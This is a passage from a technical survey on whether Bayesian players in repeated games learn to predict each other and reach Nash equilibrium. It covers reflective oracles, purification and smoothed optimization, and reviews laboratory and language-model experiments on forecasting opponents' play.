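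The menus in Kang's simulations avoid the impossibility because they are less rich than Nachbar's theorem requires. The eight-entry menu for the prisoner's dilemma contains "always defect" but lacks an entry that would cooperate forever against it, which the relabeling condition requires. Nachbar's theorem does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, but it does cover battle of the sexes, another of Kang's test games, at every discount factor. If a menu for that game is learnable and contains near-optimal strategies for both players, it must also omit some strategies that the relabeling condition requires.

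Kang also excludes MM* games, and explains this as excluding games without a pure equilibrium. The exclusion is narrower than that. Consider this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |

The game has no pure equilibrium, because player 1 prefers bottom against left and top against right, while player 2 prefers left against top and right against bottom. Yet player 1's modified maxmin is 2, which she gets by playing top, and her minmax is 1, so the game is outside MM* and satisfies Kang's assumption.

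Patient players can settle on top and left in this game. With a discount factor of at least 1/2, player 1 gives up the extra payoff from bottom if player 2 would respond by playing right forever. But as in matching pennies, impatient optimising players with deterministic strategies cannot both predict the other's next action. If they did, each would choose a best reply to the other's action, and the game has no pair of actions that are best replies to each other.

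## Where beliefs that contain the truth could come from

A player who knows her opponent's strategy has a belief that contains the truth, but she has nothing left to learn. Theorists have tried to construct beliefs that leave her something to learn and still give positive probability to the strategy an optimizing opponent will play. One approach assumes that the players are in equilibrium but uncertain about each other's payoffs. Another constructs a set of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that set. Players whose beliefs don't contain the truth can also reach approximate equilibrium if they optimize slightly imperfectly or don't use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs.

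### Uncertainty about payoffs

Suppose each player privately receives a payoff table, or *payoff type*, before the game and keeps it throughout. The types are drawn independently, and both players know the probabilities. Suppose also that the players are in equilibrium in the larger game that includes this draw, so each knows what the other would do with each payoff type and responds optimally.

Player 1's belief is then a weighted mix of strategies, one for each type of player 2, with each type's probability as the weight. If his actual type has probability w, her belief gives his actual strategy a weight of at least w. Kalai and Lehrer used this fact in Section 6 of their 1993 paper. With countably many types, every type that can occur has positive probability, so the belief has a grain of truth, and play comes to resemble an equilibrium of the repeated game with the players' actual payoffs.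 If those payoffs are those of matching pennies, both players end up randomizing 50:50, as *Belief Learning* notes.

This explains how players can learn which game they are in. But they must know from the start how each type plays, so the construction assumes most of the coordination that Nachbar wanted to explain.

James Jordan had already studied games of this kind in 1991, also with a common prior over types. He proved that the players' *beliefs* about future play approach Nash equilibria of the game with the actual payoffs. Actual play may not approach them, and this difference matters when payoffs vary continuously, because then no single type has positive probability.

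### Perturbed matching pennies

Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 how prediction can fail in that case. A simple version of their argument uses matching pennies, where the winner earns 1 and the loser nothing. Player 1, who wins by matching, also earns a small bonus b whenever she plays H, and player 2 earns a bonus c whenever he plays H. Before the game, b and c are drawn independently and uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, and each player sees only their own bonus. Both care only about the current round.

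1. If player 1 thinks player 2 will play H with probability q, then H is worth q + b to her and T is worth 1 − q. She is indifferent only if b is exactly 1 − 2q.
2. Her forecasts do not depend on b, and there are only countably many finite histories. So only countably many values of b could ever make her indifferent, and a continuous draw misses all of them with probability one. The same holds for player 2.
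3. Neither player therefore ever randomizes, and the true probability of each next action is always 0 or 1.
4. If both players' forecasts became accurate, each would know the other's next action, and in matching pennies they can't then both be optimizing.

So whatever the players believe, at least one of them fails to learn to predict, and their play does not approach the mixed equilibrium. According to the summary of the theorem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), this happens for almost every realization of the payoffs.

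Even players in equilibrium in the larger game cannot avoid this. In round 1 of that equilibrium, each player chooses H if their bonus is positive, so the other expects H with probability 0.5. If player 1 plays H, player 2 learns that player 1's bonus, b, is between 0 and 0.1. In round 2, player 1 plays H only if b is above a higher cutoff, 0.047, so player 2 expects H with probability 0.526. The table follows two players with b = 0.064 and c = 0.02.

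| Round | Forecast that player 1 plays H | Player 1 plays | Forecast that player 2 plays H | Player 2 plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | H | 0.500 | H |
| 2 | 0.526 | H | 0.476 | T |
| 3 | 0.514 | T | 0.464 | T |
| 4 | 0.507 | H | 0.470 | H |
| Limit | 0.510 | | 0.468 | |

Each round roughly halves the range in which a player's bonus could lie, and after ten rounds the range is at most about 0.0005 wide. But the next cutoff always falls inside that range, so the next action stays close to 50-50. The forecasts approach (1 + c)/2 and (1 − b)/2, which are the mixed-equilibrium probabilities of the game with these payoffs.

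John Harsanyi described this effect for one-shot games in 1973, and economists call it *purification*. Players who never randomize look random to anyone who cannot see their exact payoffs. If the bonuses had to be multiples of 0.001, the halving would soon have to stop, and the players would have to actually randomize.

### Equilibrium as an outside observer sees it

Whether these players have learned to predict depends on whose forecasts we compare theirs with. Someone who knew both c and player 2's strategy could predict his next action with certainty, and compared with that forecast, player 1's is off by about 1/2 in every round. But player 1 predicts as well, from the first round on, as someone who knows what each type of player 2 would do but not his actual type.

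*Belief Learning* makes a similar point about an outside observer who knows how each type plays but not which types occurred. If the players learn to predict in the weaker sense, this observer's forecasts converge to an equilibrium of the game with the actual payoffs. Play eventually looks like an equilibrium to a different observer, who knows the payoffs but not how the types play.

*Bayesian learning and convergence to Nash equilibria without common priors* (Nyarko, 1998) gives an example where beliefs and play differ. Two players earn 1 each if they play top and left or bottom and right, and nothing otherwise. Before the game, each privately receives an endless list of fair coin tosses and then plays according to the list. Each knows that the other does this, so in every round each gives the other's two actions equal probability, which makes either action optimal. Their beliefs form the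 game's mixed equilibrium, but in about half of all rounds they play a pair of actions that is not an equilibrium of the stage game.

Nyarko also weakens Jordan's assumption of a common prior, assuming instead that each player's initial belief gives positive probability to any event about their own type and the path of play that has positive true probability. The players' forecasts of future play, based only on the public history, then merge, and their limits are distributions that some Nash equilibrium could generate. For patient players, the underlying beliefs form only a subjective equilibrium, because they may still be wrong about what would happen after a deviation. This condition is weaker than Kalai and Lehrer's because it applies before the types are drawn, so player 1 need not be able to predict what player 2's actual type will do. Nyarko also assumes that types are independent.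 Nyarko's earlier work showed that without independence, the beliefs of myopic players converge to correlated equilibria, in which the players' actions can be statistically dependent.

Matthew Jackson and Ehud Kalai also emphasized purification in a 1999 paper on recurring games, in which new players take over the roles each time. These results may be enough for an economist who wants to know whether equilibrium describes observed behavior, but they do not help a player in matching pennies win more often.

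### A set of strategies that contains its own best responses

The second approach, which needs no equilibrium over types, is to find a set of strategies that contains a best response for any player who considers all of them possible. Kalai and Lehrer's family of trigger strategies g₀, g₁, …, g∞ contains a best response whatever prior weights a player gives the strategies, according to *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016). The family loses this property if tit-for-tat is added.

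As with finite menus, adding the missing best response to a set changes the best responses, so the set has to be a fixed point of this process.

The set of all computable strategies is not one. Kusum (2026) explains why in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*. No algorithm can list exactly the computable probability distributions. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction uses a larger class, which does contain a predictor that gives weight to everything in the class. But this predictor's forecasts are only *limit computable*, meaning that an algorithm can produce approximations that converge to them, but no one can tell how close the current approximation is. Giving all programs access to an oracle, a device that answers questions no algorithm can answer, does not solve the problem if the oracle's answers are deterministic. The best predictor for the new class is again too complex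 for programs with that oracle, and the same problem recurs with each stronger oracle.

Benya Fallenstein and colleagues found a way around this in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). Programs can toss coins and query the oracle about any program, including themselves. A query consists of a program T, a history h and a fraction p. The oracle answers yes if T outputs 1 after h with probability above p, and no if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may randomize.

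The last rule removes the liar paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes with probability 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rule allows the oracle to randomize in that case.

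Some programs have a positive probability of running forever without choosing an action. The oracle's answers assign this missing probability to one action or the other, which turns every program into a proper strategy. A program can then find the action probabilities of any other program by querying the oracle with p = 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten queries locate a probability to within about a thousandth. No program has to simulate another, so two players can predict each other without an endless loop of simulations.

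### Why the best response is in the set

Let the set consist of every strategy that a program with access to the same reflective oracle can carry out. It includes all computable strategies, and Wyeth and colleagues show in two steps that it also contains what a Bayesian player needs.

First, the set contains a forecasting rule that gives every strategy in the set at least some fixed positive weight. The rule needs the probabilities that all the other programs assign to the history, and it can get them from the oracle.

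Second, the set contains a best response to these forecasts. A program can compute the expected value of each action to any desired accuracy, since discounting makes the remote future negligible. But if two actions have exactly the same value, no finite computation will reveal the tie. So the player uses an auxiliary program that outputs 1 with probability

½ × [value of H − value of T + 1],

where values lie between 0 and 1, and queries whether this probability is above 1/2. If H is better, the answer is yes. If T is better, it is no. If they tie, the answer may be random, but then either action is optimal.

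If all players use this forecasting rule and respond optimally, each player's belief about the others contains a grain of truth, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies and play comes to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game. Leike and colleagues built the main tools in 2016 and said this result would follow, but Wyeth and colleagues proved it. They also corrected the earlier claim that the players must know the others are Bayesian.

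In matching pennies with impatient players, choices approach 50:50 even though a Bayesian player never needs to randomize. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers to queries about ties. Foster and Young's argument does not apply because it draws payoffs from a continuous distribution, which almost never produces computable numbers, and payoffs here must be computable. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle can also make the two actions exactly equal in value through how it assigns the missing probability of programs that never halt.

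Nachbar's theorem does not apply either, because the set violates the first part of the richness condition. Consider a strategy that, in round t, queries what the t-th program on a list of all programs would do and then plays the other action. Every deterministic strategy in the set is on this list, and if it is in place t, it is certain to play a different action from this strategy in round t. Richness would require the set to contain a deterministic strategy for which this never happens.

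### What a reflective oracle costs

The original proof that reflective oracles exist does not show how to find one, but Leike and colleagues give a procedure that approximates one. At stage k, it assigns rough answer probabilities to the first k queries and runs the programs for k steps to check for contradictions. It then refines the answers and extends them to the next query, or backtracks if no extension works. Each stage has only finitely many options, and some infinite sequence of extensions works, so every answer eventually stops changing. But no one can tell when that has happened, so the procedure shows that approximation is possible in principle but is not a practical algorithm.

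The players must also share an oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and they can give different answers where the rules allow more than one. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption that is hard to justify, and suggest that it might suit members of a common culture. The players need not know each other's strategies, but they rely on the oracle to resolve ties and fill gaps in a mutually consistent way. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to explain how strangers come to predict each other.

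If players do not know the game, a grain of truth is not enough to lead them to Nash equilibrium. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players don't know that they are playing matching pennies. Player 1 repeats H, H, T, and player 2 always plays H, so player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds. Each player gives weight to every possibility in the class but believes that any departure from their current plan would very probably bring a payoff of zero forever. Player 2 therefore keeps playing H, even though he could win every round by playing T, T, H.

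Thompson sampling solves this problem. It works like the posterior sampling described earlier, except that the player follows each plan for enough rounds to cover nearly all the discounted payoff before she draws again. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, 44 rounds cover 99% of it. If all players do this in any computable game, the probability that each is playing an ε-best response goes to 1. The players don't need to know at the start that they have opponents.

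### Players who include themselves in their beliefs

So far, a player has treated her own choice as separate from the opponent she is learning about. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose hypotheses describe the agent and its surroundings together. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as everyone else's, and can treat its own choice as evidence about how similar agents will choose.

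This changes what counts as a best response. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, suppose a player thinks that the other player's current action will match hers with probability r, whichever action she takes. Cooperating is then worth 3r − 5(1 − r) and defecting is worth 5(1 − r), so in a single round she cooperates if r is above 10/13, or about 0.77. Kalai and Lehrer's players would defect, because they hold the opponent's action fixed when comparing their own actions.

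Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents, given a grain of truth, converge to what they call subjective embedded equilibria. They also construct a universal predictor that supplies the grain of truth and can replace a reflective oracle. But these equilibria can include mutual cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, which isn't a Nash equilibrium, so this work solves mutual prediction without explaining Nash play.

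Kusum relaxes the grain of truth in another way, by considering a player who has a good model of only part of the process. Suppose we write a game as one sequence of alternating actions, first player 1's and then player 2's. The rule "player 2 copies player 1's previous action" then determines every second entry but not the others. The others may not follow any program, so there may be no true hypothesis about the whole sequence.

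The universal predictor for the reflective-oracle class learns such rules anyway. Kusum compares it with a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. This hypothesis is in the class, so the predictor gives it positive weight. The two make identical forecasts wherever the rule is silent, and those terms cancel. What remains is a bound on the log errors for the entries that the rule covers:

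Σ ln(1 / forecast probability of the correct entry) ≤ L ln 2,

where L is the length in bits of the rule's description, plus a constant. If L is 100, the predictor can give the correct entry a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times.

### Slightly imperfect optimization

Noguchi (2006), in *Bayesian Learning with Bounded Rationality*, keeps Bayes' rule and gives up exact optimization. Each player maximizes expected discounted payoffs plus a small bonus for randomizing. In a single round with two actions, the bonus could be

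−(1/κ) × [π ln π + (1 − π) ln(1 − π)],

where π is the probability of playing H and κ is a large number. If H is worth Δ more than T, the best choice is then π = 1/(1 + e^(−κΔ)). With κ = 20, a player 1 who wants to match in matching pennies plays H with probability 0.5 if her forecast of H is 0.5, with probability 0.69 if it is 0.52, and almost always if it is 0.7. The bonus is never more than 0.035, so she gives up at most that much per round.

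These players randomize without being exactly indifferent, so Foster and Young's argument fails for them. In the perturbed game with b = 0.064 and c = 0.02, each player follows the smooth rule exactly if player 1 plays H with probability 0.513, player 2 plays H with probability 0.469, and both know these probabilities. The exact equilibrium probabilities are 0.510 and 0.468. A small change in payoffs changes the smooth rule's probabilities only slightly, but it would make exact optimizers stop randomizing.

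Noguchi's first theorem starts from any ε > 0 and any prior for each player. It states that there are new priors with two properties:

- Each new prior learns to predict, to within ε, every opponent's strategy that the old prior could learn.
- For any stage game and any discount factors, if the bonuses for randomizing are small enough, the players' forecasts of each other's actual strategies are eventually within ε of the truth, with probability one.

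The second theorem follows from comparing payoffs under the players' forecasts with payoffs under the true probabilities. For any ε and any upper limit on the discount factors, there are priors with which the players' strategies eventually form an ε-Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The same priors work for every stage game, so the players need not know each other's payoffs. The theorem applies to the strategies themselves as well as the path of play, whereas Kalai and Lehrer had to change behavior off the path. No such change is needed here because smooth players take every action with at least some minimum probability, so every finite history can occur.

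Convergence is only approximate because the players never optimize exactly and their forecasts may stay off by up to ε forever. A player who wants smaller errors must start with a different prior.

The theorem also shows that broad beliefs do not by themselves prevent convergence, since the new priors can learn nearly everything that any given prior can. Nachbar's impossibility result still holds for approximately optimal players, but Noguchi traces it to the requirement that a player be able to predict her opponents under many strategies of her own, not just the one she actually uses.

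However, the priors are not entirely independent. Noguchi builds each prior from a list of conditioning rules, the ways of sorting histories described earlier, and requires each player's list to cover rules derived from the other players' lists. So the players still need some advance agreement on which regularities to look for, though not on which strategies to expect.

### Testing hypotheses instead of updating beliefs

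Noguchi's construction adapts a method that Foster and Young published in 2003 for non-Bayesian players. A player has one hypothesis at a time, instead of spreading probability over many strategies, and proceeds as follows.

1. She adopts a hypothesis about her opponent's strategy, for example that his action probabilities depend in a certain way on the last few rounds.
2. She plays a smooth approximate best response to it.
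3. From time to time she starts a test, and records his actions over a long stretch of rounds.
4. If the observed frequencies are within a set tolerance of what the hypothesis implies, she keeps it. Otherwise she draws a new hypothesis at random, with some chance of landing near any hypothesis in the set.

Each rejection amounts to abandoning her prior, which a Bayesian never does.

In matching pennies, suppose player 1's hypothesis is that player 2 plays H with probability 0.8. With κ = 20, she plays H nearly always. If player 2 thinks she plays H with probability 0.3, he also plays H nearly always. Both hypotheses fail their tests, and both players draw new ones. They stop only when each hypothesis roughly matches the behavior that the other produces, which here requires both hypothesized probabilities to be close to 1/2. Foster and Young proved that with a small enough tolerance, long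 enough tests and sharp enough responses, the players' strategies form an ε-equilibrium of the repeated game at least a fraction 1 − ε of the time.

The players find equilibrium by accident, which can take a very long time. If the tolerance is 0.05 and both players draw their hypotheses uniformly, only about one pair in 10,000 passes both tests. Tests of 1,000 rounds would be too short, because a correct hypothesis would fail about 0.15% of them by chance, and the players would spend most of their time searching. With tests of 10,000 rounds, such a failure would require a deviation of ten standard errors. But trying 10,000 pairs would then take about 100 million rounds, even if the game has only two actions and the hypotheses ignore the history.

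### Rules that ignore the opponent's payoffs

Hypothesis testing is an *uncoupled* rule, meaning that a player's actions may depend on her own payoffs and on past play, but not on her opponent's payoffs. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved a general limit on such rules in 2003. *Belief Learning* summarizes their paper and a follow-up as showing that no uncoupled rule with bounded memory leads to equilibrium play in every stage game.

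A game from the follow-up paper shows why, for players who remember only the last round.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Center** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is bottom and right. Suppose a rule must settle on a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. Then a player whose last action was a best reply must repeat it, because for all she knows the opponent's was one too, in which case they are already in equilibrium and should stay there. In each of the other eight cells, exactly one player is best replying. In the right column it is player 1, who therefore never moves down, and in the bottom row it is player 2, who therefore never moves right. From any other cell, both players would have to move at once to reach the equilibrium, but one of them always stays put, so play reaches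 the equilibrium only if it starts there.

Foster and Young's result is compatible with this limit because their players never settle permanently. They are near equilibrium most of the time, but occasionally a test fails by chance and the search starts again. Noguchi's players also ignore each other's payoffs, but the memory bound does not apply to them because they use the whole history. The previous section's limit on beliefs that ignore the opponent's payoffs does not apply either, because these players make only approximately optimal choices and approximately correct forecasts.

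## Tests with people and with language models

Experimenters who want to test the accuracy of players' forecasts have to ask for them, because a record of play contains only actions. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked roughly 300 people for forecasts while they played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a laboratory. In 2026, several research groups asked language models similar questions, usually about opponents whose exact strategies the researchers knew.

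### How well people forecast

In the laboratory game, each player earned 51 points if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 63 and the other player 22. Some people played games of exactly eight rounds. For the others, a game continued after each round with probability 7/8, which is above the 1/2 needed for the grim trigger to be an equilibrium with these payoffs. Everyone played a series of games, each with a new, randomly chosen partner. From the fifth game on, they also stated in every round how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate, and more accurate forecasts gave them a better chance of a bonus. The experimenters did not mention forecasts before then, so that the question would not change how people approached the game.

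In the May 2022 version of the paper, which appeared in 2024 as *Beliefs in Repeated Games: An Experiment*, people's forecasts in the later games were accurate on average. Over all rounds, the average forecast differed from the actual cooperation rate by less than one percentage point in the eight-round games and by about two in the open-ended ones. But people underestimated cooperation by 11 points in round 1 of the open-ended games and overestimated it by 9.5 points in round 7 of the eight-round games.

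People also looked ahead. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, they put the probability of cooperation in round 8 below 60% if that round was the last, and above 95% if the game might continue. No rule that uses only the actions in the current game could produce both forecasts, because the histories are identical. People also didn't simply report what they had seen in earlier games, since 58% of their round 1 forecasts were more than 20 percentage points away from the cooperation rate they had experienced.

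The average forecast can be right even if most individual forecasts are wrong, so Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel also checked whether each forecast fell in the correct third of the scale from 0 to 100. In round 1, 73% did in the eight-round games and 67% in the open-ended ones. In round 2, these figures rose to 83% and 80%. People did worst in open-ended games after they had cooperated in round 1 and their partner had defected. Only 29% of their forecasts were then in the correct third.

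This is a weaker kind of accuracy than the theorems guarantee. Suppose 80% of partners always cooperate and 20% always defect. An 80% forecast of cooperation in round 1 is perfect by the experimenters' standard, but it is 20 or 80 percentage points away from the true probability for the player's own partner. She is like a player who knows how each type behaves but not which type she is facing. Most games were also short, so from one game to the next people mainly learned how the population played.

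That population's behavior was changing. With experience, many of the larger forecast errors shrank, but those in round 7 of the eight-round games and round 1 of the open-ended games did not. In both cases people revised their forecasts in the right direction, but others' behavior changed faster than the forecasts did.

### Whether choices fitted beliefs

To find out what people expected off the path, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel inferred their beliefs over ten strategies. Suppose a player considers only "always defect", "always cooperate" and the grim trigger, and forecasts that her partner will cooperate in round 1 with probability 0.6. She must then give "always defect" a weight of 0.4. If she defects in round 1 while her partner cooperates, the grim trigger implies that her partner will defect in round 2, and "always cooperate" implies cooperation. If she then forecasts cooperation in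 round 2 with probability 0.1, she must initially have given "always cooperate" a weight of 0.06 and the grim trigger 0.54.

The calculation assumes that people update by Bayes' rule, so it cannot test whether they do. Few individuals experienced enough informative histories, so the researchers pooled people who seemed to use the same strategy. For the open-ended games, they estimated the following:

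| Strategy a player used | Share of players using it | Share that its users expected |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 36% | 25% |
| Grim trigger | 18% | 80% |
| Always cooperate | 11% | 80% |
| Always defect | 9% | 100% |

Some of these groups were very small, with only about 14 people classified as always defecting and about seven as always cooperating. The estimate for the defectors is also hard to reconcile with the play those people must have seen, since more than 80% of players cooperated in round 1.

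Most choices fitted these beliefs. In the open-ended games, 84% of players used strategies that were very close to the best of the ten, given their users' beliefs. The main exception was "always cooperate", which was the worst of the ten for people who expected most others to cooperate unconditionally. Players who chose it may have cared about their partners' payoffs.

The differences in beliefs lasted because players who use tit-for-tat, the grim trigger or "always cooperate" behave identically until someone defects. Most pairs began by cooperating, and histories that would distinguish these strategies were rare. This resembles a subjective equilibrium. The largest group lost little by being wrong, since tit-for-tat earned 94% of what the best of the ten strategies would have earned against the actual population.

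In the eight-round games, the only exact equilibrium outcome is defection throughout, yet most people cooperated until near the end. Slight optimism about the last rounds was enough to make this worthwhile. Cooperating until near the end is also close to an approximate equilibrium, as in the 100-round game described earlier, because a player whose partner uses the grim trigger can gain at most 12 points, or 1.5 per round, by defecting in the last round. With experience, people began to defect earlier, and their beliefs shifted in the same direction. The average weight they gave to a strategy that cooperates conditionally until round 7 and then defects rose from 6% to 30%.

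Gill and Rosokha (2024), in *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked participants directly for their beliefs about strategies instead of inferring them from forecasts. Participants chose from a list of ten strategies and, in the first and last games, stated their beliefs over the same list. These beliefs became more accurate with experience, and most participants chose strategies that performed well given what they believed. However, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel cite an experiment by John Duffy and colleagues in which people failed to respond optimally even though they knew their opponents were robots using the grim trigger, and so had nothing to learn about them.

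### A model that predicted but did not respond

The same gap between forecast and response appeared in early tests of language models. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and other models current in 2023. In one test, GPT-4 played ten rounds of battle of the sexes against an opponent that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time, so the players coordinated in only half the rounds.

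When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the opponent's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 on, or from round 3 when it was only observing the game. It could therefore forecast the opponent's actions but did not use the forecasts. The researchers then had it predict before choosing, the one-step rule called social chain of thought. With this prompt, it began to alternate in round 5.

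They also had 195 people play ten rounds each of battle of the sexes and the prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4, either with or without the prompt. In battle of the sexes, the prompt increased coordination and people's scores. In the prisoner's dilemma, it slightly increased mutual cooperation but made no clear difference to people's scores.

### Convergence in self-play

Kang tested whether a newer model, Qwen 3.5-27B, would reach equilibrium over a longer game, using three ways of choosing actions:

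- *Direct choice*: the model named an action, with its reasoning switched off.
- *Predict, then act*: the model used the prompt from Akata and colleagues.
- *Sampling and planning*: the model sampled a label for the opponent's strategy from a list, and the procedure then simulated future play to choose a response. This is posterior-sampling best response in practice.

Two copies of the model played each other in five games: the prisoner's dilemma, battle of the sexes, a promotion game between two firms, a game in which one player helps and the other can work or shirk, and a game in which a seller chooses quality and a buyer decides whether to buy. Kang ran each combination 20 times. Every run lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued after each round with probability 3/4. The scores come from rounds 190 to 200.

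In the first experiment, a round counted as a success if the actions matched either an equilibrium of the stage game or the path of a chosen cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. All three methods scored 100% in all five games, except that direct choice scored 0% in the seller–buyer game. The prisoner's dilemma is an easy test because mutual defection counts as a success, and a myopic player can see that defecting is the better choice without a forecast.

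In the second experiment, each agent was given a description of a particular cooperative strategy in its prompt and told to expect the opponent to follow it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that strategy was to cooperate, punish an unprovoked defection for three rounds and then forgive. Agents using sampling and planning followed the prescribed path in 99.5% to 100% of the scored rounds, while the rate for the other two methods was 0% in every game.

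In a third experiment, the agents did not know the payoffs and saw only noisy observations of their own payoffs. The table shows the share of scored rounds in which play matched the prescribed path.

| Game | Sampling and planning, known payoffs | Sampling and planning, unknown payoffs | Predict, then act, unknown payoffs | Direct choice, unknown payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 100% | 78.6% | 0% | 0% |
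| Prisoner's dilemma | 99.5% | 72.7% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Promotion | 100% | 75.9% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Helper and recipient | 99.5% | 79.1% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Seller and buyer | 100% | 75.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

With unknown payoffs, sampling and planning still scored 100% in the prisoner's dilemma by the first experiment's looser standard, so the 27% of rounds that missed the prescribed path were presumably mutual defection.

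These results agree with the theorems for myopic and far-sighted players, but they provide little evidence about how players come to predict each other. Both copies received the same description of what to expect, so each copy's expectations were nearly correct from the start. Kang therefore calls the second experiment a test of whether the model can carry out a cooperative strategy once it has favorable beliefs. The agents also identified opponents from short lists of strategies, and the lists for which Kang verifies the learning assumption leave out strategies that look alike on a cooperative path. An opponent built on a different model, or given different instructions, would have been a harder test.

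Sampling and planning also differs from the predict-then-act prompt by both inferring a whole strategy and comparing long-run payoffs, and the experiment cannot show how much each difference contributes. The experiment also does not measure forecasts, so an agent that gives cooperation a probability of 70% and one that gives it 99% may both cooperate and get the same score.

### Measuring models' forecasts directly

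Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, compared a model's forecasts with its opponent's true action probabilities, as the definition of learning to predict requires. They used hide-and-seek, another name for matching pennies. Some opponents were learners. The simplest estimated how often the model chose each action, and more sophisticated ones assumed that the model was also learning about them. All the opponents followed fixed rules, so the researchers could calculate the true probability of the next action after any history.

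GPT-5.4 could apply such a rule when given one, with forecasts within 0.001 of the truth in 96% of 54 cases. When it had to infer the opponent's behavior from the history alone, its mean squared error over 216 forecasts was 0.064, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25. When it was also asked to state what the opponent expected, its mean squared error was 0.059, but the difference could be due to chance.

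In a separate set of 54 decisions, the researchers told GPT-5.4 what the opponent expected it to do. Its mean squared error fell from 0.043 to 0.015, and it chose the best reply in 96% of cases instead of 67%. So it was much better at using information about the opponent than at working it out from play. But each match had only nine forecasts, so these tests can't show whether the errors would have disappeared over a longer game.

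Xie and colleagues also found that a model can play better without forecasting well. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good moves. One version of this training raised its average payoff against a sophisticated learner from −13.5 to 2.3 per 50-round match when it was trying to match the opponent, and from −14.4 to −1.2 when it was trying to mismatch. A second version also improved its play, but the resulting model's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.131 over six matches, while always forecasting 1/2 would have given 0.052. In this game, forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 have the same best reply, so a player can choose the best move as long as its forecast is on the correct side of 1/2.

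Training on the true probabilities worked better, mostly when the model was also told the opponent's type and settings. Its error was 0.012 with this information and 0.052 without it. When half the training examples left the information out, the model's error on histories alone was about a third lower than when every example included it.

### Identifying strategies and updating beliefs

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, asked a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to pick its opponent's strategy from a list of five. The model played 50 prisoner's dilemmas of 30 rounds against each opponent. After reasoning about a round, it identified "always defect" 96% of the time and "always cooperate" 88%, but tit-for-tat only 51%, random play 26% and the grim trigger 21%.

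The model can identify an opponent's strategy poorly and still forecast its play well. The model saw only the last ten rounds. If both players defected in all ten, then tit-for-tat, a triggered grim trigger and "always defect" fit the history equally well. They also lead to the same next round if the model defects again. Against random play, the model didn't need to identify the opponent, because defecting was the best response anyway.

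The mistake led to large losses against tit-for-tat. As defections accumulated, the model increasingly identified the opponent as one who always defects, and it gave the optimal action an average probability of only 35%. Yet testing the opponent would have sacrificed little by then. Mutual defection gave each player 1 a round and mutual cooperation 3, and under the prompt, the game had a 70% chance of continuing after each round. Suppose a player cooperates for two rounds, because tit-for-tat would start cooperating only in the second. She then keeps cooperating if the opponent cooperated in that round, and otherwise returns to defecting. With a discount factor of 0.7, this is worth 2.1 against tit-for-tat and 0.49 against an opponent who keeps defecting. Defecting forever is worth 1, so the test is worthwhile if tit-for-tat has a posterior weight above 51/161, or about 32%. In 95% of the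 rounds in which the model ended up with the wrong answer about tit-for-tat, it had favored the right one earlier in its reasoning.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested belief updating directly. They gave three open models two possible opponent types and tracked how the models' beliefs changed with each action. They asked the models for their beliefs and also trained simple statistical predictors to infer the opponent's type from the models' internal activations. Bayes' rule gives the correct change in the log odds between the two types after each action. For the beliefs read from the activations, the correlation between the actual and correct changes fell to less than half its initial value by round 10, and the actual changes became too small. This is a problem for applying the merging theorem to such models, because the theorem assumes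 Bayesian updating in every round.

The researchers also compared the models' choices with best responses to the beliefs read from their activations. The opponents in this test chose each action with a fixed probability, so it was optimal to play the best reply to those probabilities in every round. Responding optimally to the extracted beliefs would have raised the payoff in about 95% of games. This doesn't establish that the models held those beliefs in any strong sense, because the researchers had used the correct answers to train the predictors that read the activations. A similar predictor that used only the visible history did almost as well on this task. The models therefore did worse than they could have by counting the opponent's past actions and choosing the best reply.
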